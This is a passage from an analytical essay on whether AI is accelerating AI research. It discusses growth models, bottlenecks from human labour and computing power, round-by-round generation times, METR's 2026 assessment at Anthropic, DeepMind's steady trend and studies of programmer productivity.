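The argument so far has assumed that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that it can do 80 percent of the work and does it ten times faster, while people do the rest at their usual speed. A project that took 100 days now takes 8 days for AI's part and 20 for people's part, so it runs 3.6 times faster. Making AI another ten times faster raises the speedup only to 4.8, and it can't exceed 5 however fast AI gets.

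Bottlenecks like this, which Thorstad also raises, weaken a loop more than they weaken a single speedup. At the start, AI's part takes up 80 percent of the time, so making AI 1 percent faster makes research about 0.8 percent faster. Once AI is ten times faster, its part takes up only 8 days out of 28, and making it another 1 percent faster makes research only about 0.3 percent faster. If r is 1.4, the loop accelerates only while AI's part takes up more than 71 percent of the time (1 divided by 1.4). In this example, the loop stops accelerating when research as a whole is about 1.4 times as fast as before automation.

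This result depends on people keeping the same 20 percent of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes software gains in efficiency, which let a chip do more of the work that AI can already do, from gains in capability, which shrink the share that only people can do. Starting from the 3.6-fold speedup above, a tenfold gain in efficiency raises it to 4.8, but halving the human share raises it to 5.3. A loop that only makes AI more efficient therefore soon levels off, whereas one that also makes AI more capable might not.

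*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bottleneck within software. An AI system depends on many algorithms, and AI may be good at improving only some of them. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power and AI cuts one's use by a factor of 100, the total falls by only about half. Some algorithms also have limited room for improvement. If low-level code already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

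The result could be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls unless AI also starts improving the algorithms that limit everything else. We should expect roughly this pattern if AI stays good at easily measured efficiency work but never gets much better at open-ended research.

### Labor and computing power

Researchers need chips to run experiments. In a loop that improves only software, the number of chips stays fixed, but the number of automated researchers could be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work. That is enough for 20 million automated researchers, or 2 million if the estimate is ten times too high. For a company with 2,000 human researchers, even 2 million would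 be a thousandfold increase.

How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by using 2 percent more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case having plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of the other. The middle column below shows how much research effort grows when labor increases a thousandfold and computing power stays the same, assuming the two have equal weight in the formula.

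| Elasticity | Research effort | When progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times as much | r is above 1 |
| 1 | 32 times as much | r times labor's share is above 1 |
| 0.5 | Twice as much | Ideas get easier to find (β below 0) |
| 0 | No change | Ideas get easier to find (β below 0) |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions in the last column. When labor and computing power are complements, research effort hits a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that condition implausible because it would mean a constant number of human researchers could also cause an explosion.

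In the middle case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, the threshold for r depends on labor's share of research spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which models technology in general, uses a share of 70 percent, based on US data on research spending. With that share, r has to exceed 1.43, slightly more than the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates. Labor's share is probably lower in AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, and a share of one third would require r to exceed 3. But AI labor might replace some of the other things companies now spend money on, which would raise labor's share.

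Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got two contradictory estimates. Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. Taken at face value, this means they were substituting computing power for researchers, with an estimated elasticity of 2.58.

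The second calculation counts experiments close to the size of the best models, instead of raw computing power. Those models grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips got cheaper. The resulting elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The loop could explode, or a shortage of computing power could stop it almost immediately, depending on which calculation is right.

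Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing power went to research, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs in the second calculation. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training runs. A different ratio wouldn't affect the results if it were constant over time, but nobody has shown that it was. The 2.58 is also doubtful because it changed when Whitfill and Wu controlled for training compute, when it should have stayed the same.

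Much of this disagreement depends on how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth the size of the best model, they can run a thousand times as many as they could at full size. A fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions in the table. But if AI kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments, the shortage of chips would matter less and less. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small experiments already works, while some improvements help mainly at large scale. Ho and Whitfill want companies to settle the question by experiment.

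### How long each round takes

The growth equation assumes that improvements start helping with research immediately, but a company first has to design, train and test a new system. Ord calls the time each round of the feedback loop takes the generation time. In August 2026 he proved that, when improvements come in separate rounds, capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time falls toward zero fast enough.

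Suppose the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, like the intervals in Yudkowsky's scenario. Infinitely many rounds then fit into a year, so capability reaches infinity even if each round adds only one unit. If every round takes six months, only two fit into a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Even if capability started at 2 and squared itself in every round, it would still be finite after five years, though the number would have 309 digits.

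The total time can grow without limit even if each round of improvement is shorter than the last. For example, if each round's length is six months divided by its number, the rounds take 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months and keep shrinking toward zero. The first 10 rounds take about 18 months, the first 100 about 31 months and the first 1,000 about 45 months.

This changes what r above 1 implies. With rounds of fixed length, progress still outpaces every exponential, but there is no date at which it reaches infinity. Ord traces the neglect of this kind of growth to economists' usual assumption that the rate of improvement varies as a power of A, which makes anything faster than exponential reach infinity at a finite date. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, but the threshold for acceleration is also 1.)

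Growth of this in-between kind is also possible without separate rounds, but only under narrow conditions. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes to A's growth in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially, but A is finite on every date. Or suppose a capability measure grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would never become infinite, though the first few months could easily be mistaken for the start of hyperbolic growth.

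Generation times probably can't get close to zero. Ord's examples range from decades for a new way of making chips to seconds for a change in the software around a model. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would soon run out of useful changes. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although companies can keep improving an existing model without starting again.

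If generation time has a minimum, Ord thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while generations get shorter, settle into much faster exponential growth once they reach that minimum, and finally level off as the technology approaches its limits.

For forecasts of the next few years, the theorem is useful mainly because it shows how much generation time matters. If each round takes three months, a company would need two and a half years' worth of progress per round to make ten years of progress in one year. Ord's proof doesn't rule that out. He also shows that measuring returns over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude an infinite explosion unless we know the shape of the whole curve. Weak returns now can give way to stronger ones later, and strong returns can weaken.

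### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it was in mid-2026, with people still doing much of the work. They replace the assumption that R is proportional to A with two links. More efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI increases research effort. Acceleration sustains itself, without any more people or chips, if

r · e · k > 1

where k is how much capability rises with software efficiency and e is how much research effort rises with capability. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch now publishes in much smaller units than those in Ho and colleagues' paper. On this scale, k is about 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. They set r at 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. The remaining term, e, then has to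 exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and 16 successive gains of 9 percent multiply to about four. On these figures, a 1 percent improvement in software raises research effort by 0.56 percent, a little over half of the 1 percent needed for the loop to sustain its pace.

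Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would make the loop weaker still. But other reasonable changes to the assumptions would push the loop over the threshold. The 9 percent gain per point is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain to be rising. If the whole fourfold increase had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain would be 19 percent per point. They also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort was still only tripling, r would be 2.1, and a gain of just over 7 percent per point would be enough to cross the threshold.

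In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure about how much algorithmic progress speeds up as AI becomes more capable.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress, as long as companies keep adding people and chips. In the growth equation, a loop at 56 percent of the required strength eventually makes software improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would from the added people and chips alone. The multiple is 5 at 80 percent and 10 at 90 percent. Progress could therefore become very fast without accelerating indefinitely, and near the threshold, a small error in the loop's estimated strength would greatly change the forecast.

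### Why Naam's estimate is lower

Naam estimates that the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger, which puts its current strength at 10 to 20 percent of what it needs, compared with 56 percent on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. The estimates differ partly because the two sides emphasize different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues start from what staff say about their own productivity. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), points to OpenAI data in which researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. On those figures, doubling AI work adds only about 7 percent more experiments. If experiments measured research effort and r were 1, the loop would be about ten times too weak.

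That comparison probably understates what AI contributes. A shortage of chips can limit the number of experiments however useful the AI is, and counting experiments does not measure any improvement in their quality. Staff surveys probably overstate AI's contribution, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second method that produces numbers close to Naam's. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3 that converts capability gains into an equivalent number of extra AI workers. Nobody has published that share, but if it were 10 percent, the loop would have 10 to 20 percent of the strength it needs.

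| Calculation | r | Extra research effort from 1% better software | Strength (1 is the threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff report a fourfold gain | 1 | 0.56% | 0.56 |
| Running AI takes 10% of research spending | 1 | 0.10–0.20% | 0.10–0.20 |
| AI does all the research (Chan and colleagues) | 1.2–1.9 | 1% | 1.2–1.9 |

The last row describes a future in which AI does all the research, so it doesn't contradict the other two. If AI's share of research keeps growing, the loop should get stronger, and a loop that is too weak now could cross the threshold later.

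Naam doubts that full automation would be enough to keep the loop speeding up, because he thinks large numbers of AI researchers add much less than these models assume. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, and Chan and colleagues' figures imply an even larger benefit. Naam reviews experiments with teams of AI agents and finds returns that look logarithmic or worse. If research output rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, going from a thousand to a million would only double it. The loop would then eventually fade, even if ideas became harder to find only very slowly.

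This is a serious objection to assuming that each additional automated researcher adds as much as the last. But Naam's evidence mostly concerns whether bigger teams can solve harder problems, and he accepts that they can solve many problems faster. The returns to more agents could be much better than logarithmic if software progress comes mainly from thousands of small, separate improvements, but Naam is probably closer to the truth if it depends on a few difficult ideas.

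### What past trends imply about r

Nearly all the data behind these estimates of r come from years when people did most of the research. When software improves at a steady rate, growing effort must be exactly offsetting the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In the growth equation this means that

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. If software efficiency triples every year, r is 1 if research effort also triples, 1.6 if effort doubles and 0.7 if it grows fivefold. A perfectly straight trend line in software efficiency is therefore compatible with a loop that explodes and with one that fades.

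The growth rate of software is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, which imply very different values of r if research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training of small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training of frontier models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (initial training, earlier estimate) | 1.0 |
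| 3.5-fold (all software improvements) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all software improvements, 2026 estimate) | 2.1 |

As the difference between the first two rows suggests, part of what looks like software progress may have depended on training runs getting bigger, and they stop growing in a software-only loop. Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones, and training compute grew four- or fivefold a year while researchers were developing them.

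Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. While compute grows, software seems to improve steadily. When compute stops growing, better algorithms soon stop making AI more capable, even if automated researchers keep inventing them. In that case, the r estimated from historical data would be too high. But researchers may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more chips, and they might look for different algorithms if the supply of chips were fixed.

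How research effort is measured can also bias estimates of r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each subfield. If researchers in neighboring fields also contributed and their numbers grew faster, true effort grew faster than the count and r is lower than estimated. Chan and colleagues say r could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and because a more capable AI researcher might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

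Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a post on the blog Noahpinion. That makes an explosion less likely than if ideas were getting easier to find, but it establishes only that β is above zero, which Eth and Davidson also assume. The loop fades after full automation only if β is larger than λ.

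Even a precise historical value of r might not apply to automated research. Economists have mostly tested the growth equation on industries that grew by a few percent a year, and AI companies' staff has been doubling or tripling annually. A thousandfold increase in researchers over a few months would be far faster than either. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, and extra researchers can't start on the second step until someone has finished the first.

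## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

In 2026, companies where AI does a large share of the research began to provide evidence on this question. The most direct evidence is about how fast one company's models improve. Public benchmarks and contests cover the whole field in less detail, and studies of individual programmers measure how much AI changes one person's work.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

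From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI had sped up the company's progress. They interviewed about fifteen employees, examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The effort amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

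The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the newer slope as about 29 points a year, which implies that the older slope was about 15.

METR's overall judgment is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The judgment also draws on interviews and on private data, most of which Anthropic redacted. The team had thought a clear acceleration unlikely because returns diminish and progress depends partly on computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. METR reports that most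 of the people on the project came to accept the estimate, but some disagreement remained.

METR lists reasons why the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, more automation may soon speed up progress further, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful models became in practice. Models are also approaching the maximum scores on the benchmarks behind the index, which leaves less room to register improvement. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that improvement in Anthropic's mathematics scores has not sped up much, although AI has started to solve some of the most famous mathematics problems.

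The estimate could also be too high. AECI covers work that is easy to check, and some of Anthropic's progress did not come from using AI. The company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. This would affect the estimate a lot, because the acceleration factor is the current pace divided by the earlier one. If the earlier pace had been 18 points a year instead of 15, the factor would fall from 1.9 to 1.6.

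There is some sign that AI is already speeding up AI research. When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the speedup factor dropped to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would mean that part of the speedup isn't real. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

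### Where the line bends

An estimate of this kind compares the slopes before and after a chosen date. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the company's index implied that progress had sped up 1.86-fold or 4.28-fold, depending on the date chosen.

The same scores can give very different slopes depending on where the break in the trend is placed. Suppose a company's models gain 1 point a month for 21 months, and then a new model gains 12 points in three months. If the break is at month 21, the later slope is 4 points a month, four times the earlier one. If it is at month 12, the later period also includes nine ordinary months, so its slope is only 1.75 points a month. Neither choice is a mistake, but the late break treats one exceptional model as a new rate of progress before anyone knows whether the next model will keep up.

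By October, Anthropic had trained three more models that it had not released, so METR could see part of what followed Mythos. Including them raised the estimate from 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that they also rule out an explanation that the public models alone would allow, which is that Mythos was a one-time step up and the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

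Toby Ord has proposed a fit that combines a one-time jump with a faster slope. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and bigger runs usually bring a one-time gain. If the fit allows for that gain, Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. At that pace, the models would have gained about 21 points in a year, so a single jump of around 8 points would account for the rest of the observed gain. That jump is not implausibly large, since it equals about half a year of progress at the old pace. A similar fit by dprkay, with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it, gives 1.63 times the old pace.

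METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Ord could still be right if the Mythos training run was large compared with those of Anthropic's other recent models but in line with the company's longer-term trend. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies instead that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish, rather than on the test scores. That may well be true, but the scores are the only evidence available to the public.

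| Calculation from benchmark scores | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| April 2026, depending on the break | 1.86 or 4.28 |
| Published with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Unreleased models added (METR's main estimate) | 1.9 |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| One-time gain at Mythos, then a new slope | 1.4 or 1.63 |

Every figure in the table is above 1, so it is hard to conclude that nothing changed at Anthropic. But the figures fit both a 40 percent speedup and a doubling, which have quite different implications.

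### How much of the speedup is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the total factor is 1.9, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so the factor from AI alone is 1.72. Lifland and colleagues used almost the same number in their November forecast.

Part of the argument rules out other causes of the speedup. Training compute did not grow faster. According to 80,000 Hours, other candidates, such as a burst of hiring, new data or a big research breakthrough, may have started the speedup but can't explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, since the speedup began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. The share of Anthropic's research work that Claude carries out from start to finish, with people supervising, rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter by August. Even so, METR found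 that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Most of the help comes from AI working as an assistant. One researcher told METR that people find promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The models Anthropic released in late 2025 came out of research from the preceding months, when AI agents were less useful, so AI probably didn't start the speedup. METR agrees that other causes likely played a large role at that stage. For its account to be right, those causes must have faded as AI replaced them, while the line stayed about equally steep throughout. This could have happened, but a single cause lasting the whole year would be a simpler explanation.

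The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests such a cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic may simply have gotten the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI did. When reasoning models roughly doubled the pace of Epoch's public index in 2024, most of the gain came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration until late 2025, when their pace increased by about the same factor. If coding agents had added a second speedup to the one from reasoning models, one might expect a company that got both to be moving at four times the original pace, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once.

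This is a good objection, and it also weakens the argument from elimination. OpenAI's faster pace lasted too, even though coding agents in 2024 were not good enough to sustain it, so a speedup can evidently last for a year without help from AI. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning and algorithmic efficiency, which might rule out this explanation, but nobody else can check them.

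Another possible cause unrelated to AI is a shift of computing power from safety work to capabilities research. METR had planned to check this split at Anthropic, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's findings and wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". That seems about right. AI is probably a substantial cause, but the 80 percent figure is a guess, made by people who saw more than anyone else outside the company.

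In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic in December 2026, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute it used. This supports METR's finding that training compute was not the cause. If Mythos Preview was trained with that little compute, this also undermines Ord's reading.

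But we can learn little from it about AI's contribution. An algorithm raises the score in the same way whether a person or Claude invented it, and "recent years" include a period when AI could hardly have invented any. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the view that a shortage of chips will slow automated researchers.

### A steady line at Google DeepMind

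Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speedup in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and more investment by the organization.

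The two companies' results may be compatible, because a company that used to be slow can double its pace and still be no faster than a rival whose pace never changed. The data would show this pattern if Anthropic was partly catching up, and the 1.4 from all developers' models is weak evidence that it was. DeepMind may also benefit less from AI, since its agents seem to need more human help, or its index, which METR has not examined, may be less sensitive.

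In a late-November interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The remark contradicts the October report only if "recursive self-improvement" implies a speedup. In Ord's broad sense of the term, AI can help with a large part of the work while the pace stays the same. The pace may also have changed since the report. A measured index deserves more weight than an interview remark, although both come from a company describing itself.

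### Public trends

Outsiders can at least look for acceleration across the whole field. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to shapes with faster and faster growth, to each of four capability metrics. It also built each dataset in four ways. One draws a line between successive record-setting models, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster improvement. Three of the four metrics showed acceleration, and the main conclusions held under all four methods.

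Epoch credited the acceleration to reasoning models. People developed these models when AI agents were of little use in research, so this is a case where premise 4 looked true but the acceleration had another cause. A curve can bend upward because AI has sped up research or because researchers have found a good new method, and public scores look the same in both cases. A forum post about METR's January revision of its test, *METR Time Horizons*, attributes the faster growth in time horizons to companies using a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share is too large to keep multiplying.

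Totals for the whole industry can also mislead, because they can accelerate even when no single company does. Revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate early in 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company has 90 percent of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has 10 percent and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. A chart of the best models can show the same effect when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one.

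Contests and discoveries avoid some of the problems with benchmarks. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. Time is a natural unit, and because the improvements are public, researchers can work out who contributed them. One of METR's *Notes*, from April 2026, sorts the contributions into those by people and those by AI agents. This is more direct evidence of what caused the progress than a bend in a curve. But the model is tiny, so a trick that saves a few seconds in the speedrun may do nothing for a frontier model. The speedrun is also the kind of checkable work that AI already does best.

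In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Such counts are closer than test scores to what most people mean by progress, but they are hard to interpret because a count gives a minor bug and a famous theorem equal weight, and it rises when more people go looking. The study also predates the autumn's most famous AI-generated proofs. Even a clear jump in mathematical discoveries would not show that companies are building better AI faster, since theorems rarely help with that.

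### What happens to individual programmers

For a long time, the best evidence about AI and productivity was an experiment that found AI slowed developers down. In the first half of 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, which mostly meant a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, while economists and machine-learning experts predicted cuts of 39 and 38 percent. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet the developers still believed afterward that it had cut their time by 20 percent. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the study's abstract.

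A task that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and felt like 80. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown no longer applies. But the developers' misjudgment still matters, because much of the newer evidence is people's impressions of their own productivity.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the following February that the trial was missing some of the developers and tasks for which AI was most useful. A developer who enters a task may have to do it without AI, and by then many people didn't want to. The true speedup could therefore have been much higher than the measured one. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others. It saves a quarter of the developer's time overall, but if the developer submits only the second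 kind, the measured speedup is zero. Finding people willing to work without AI will get harder as it becomes more useful. METR decided to redesign the study.

Surveys are easier to run than trials. In a May survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported that using AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. Both can be true, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and finishing those quickly doesn't add much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates. They may be less enthusiastic users, or the 2025 trial may have made them more cautious in their estimates.

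In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. In May, METR had criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

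Code output can be measured without relying on anyone's impression. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had before AI. Kwa argues that this plausibly means an individual researcher is more than twice as productive. The simplest version of such an argument uses a formula that assumes people keep spending the same share of their time on coding however fast it gets. Eight times as much code then means that coding is eight times as productive, and total output is multiplied by 8 to the power of coding's share of the work. The multiplier is 1.5 if coding is a fifth of the work, 2 if it is a third, and 2.8 if it is half.

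The formula assumes that extra code can partly replace the other work. If it couldn't, and coding had taken half of everyone's time, even instant coding would only have doubled the amount of code, because each project would still have needed just as much other work. An eightfold increase seems to rule that out, though it might only mean that each piece of code is worth less than before. One reply to Kwa's post describes a team that tests more product ideas than it used to and finds good ones about as often. Some of Anthropic's code is also for products, which do not improve the next model. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

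### From uplift to acceleration

A twelvefold uplift for researchers can be consistent with a twofold acceleration for the company, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment, reasons backward from its result.

Capability grows because companies use more computing power for training and find better algorithms. More productive researchers speed up only the algorithms. If computing power supplied a share s of the earlier progress and keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve (2 − s)/(1 − s) times as fast as before. Researchers also need chips to run experiments, and AI doesn't supply those. If labor and experiments matter equally, multiplying labor by some factor multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress only by the square root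 of that factor, so doubling the overall pace requires multiplying labor by the square of the figure in the middle column.

| Computing power's share of earlier progress | Algorithms must improve | Uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 3 times as fast | 9 |
| One third | 2.5 times as fast | 6 |
| One fifth | 2.25 times as fast | 5 |

Cotra's range roughly matches the first two rows. The third is closer to Kaplan's account, in which algorithms matter most. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. This "lines up surprisingly well" with the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported.

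The match is less impressive because the required uplift depends heavily on labor's assumed share of research effort. In the middle row, raising that share from half to 70 percent lowers the required uplift to under 4, while reducing it to 30 percent raises the uplift to 21. Nearly any answer the staff might have given would have matched some reasonable version of the calculation.

The same arithmetic is more useful for predicting how much a given productivity gain would speed up progress. If AI makes every researcher twice as productive, algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast. If half of all progress comes from computing power, capability then grows only 1.2 times as fast. A speedup that small would be very hard to detect in an index as noisy as AECI, so DeepMind could report a steady trend even if AI were helping its researchers a great deal.

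A constant uplift from AI can't sustain a faster pace of progress. The growth equation implies that software can keep improving at twice its old rate only if the exponential growth rate of research effort also doubles. A company whose research effort used to triple every year would need it to grow ninefold every year. If hiring and chips still supply a threefold increase, AI has to supply another threefold increase every year. A company that got a single large boost from coding agents would speed up and then gradually return toward its old pace.

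### Which premises this evidence supports

METR's assessment bears mainly on premise 4, that automated research raises the rate of AI progress. Before 2026 that premise rested on models and thought experiments. Now one company's measured progress has sped up, by an uncertain amount, while AI did a growing part of its research. DeepMind's steady index is a reason not to assume that every company with good coding agents gets the same result.

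Premise 5, that the rise feeds on itself, is a separate matter. In November, *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) distinguished two conclusions that people were drawing from METR's assessment. The first is that AI research will soon be fully automated, and Davidson updated strongly towards it. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating, even with a fixed number of chips. Davidson updated only moderately on this and wrote that it "still could go either way".

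Davidson divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The first link turned out to be much stronger than Davidson had thought, since a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in research labor.

A shortage of computing power would show up in the second link. If labor and computing power are complements with an elasticity of 0.5, as in the previous section's example, unlimited labor can only double research effort. But according to Cotra's arithmetic, doubling Anthropic's overall pace requires algorithms to improve well over twice as fast. If METR's central estimate is right and AI is the main cause, labor and computing power must be easier to substitute for each other than in that example, or extra effort must pay off more than proportionally. The strictest bottlenecks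 therefore look less likely. They would still be possible at Ord's figure of 1.4, because algorithms would need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. Davidson thinks the most plausible version of the bottleneck argument was always that computing power becomes a problem later, when there is much more AI labor.

Evidence about the third link depends on how much of the speedup came from AI. Davidson points out that anyone who accepts that progress got faster must become more confident in at least one link. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was mostly benefiting from reinforcement learning, then research effort produced more progress than expected, which strengthens the third link but not the first. But a new method that produces large gains for a year may produce few afterward, so this would be only a weak reason to expect compounding.

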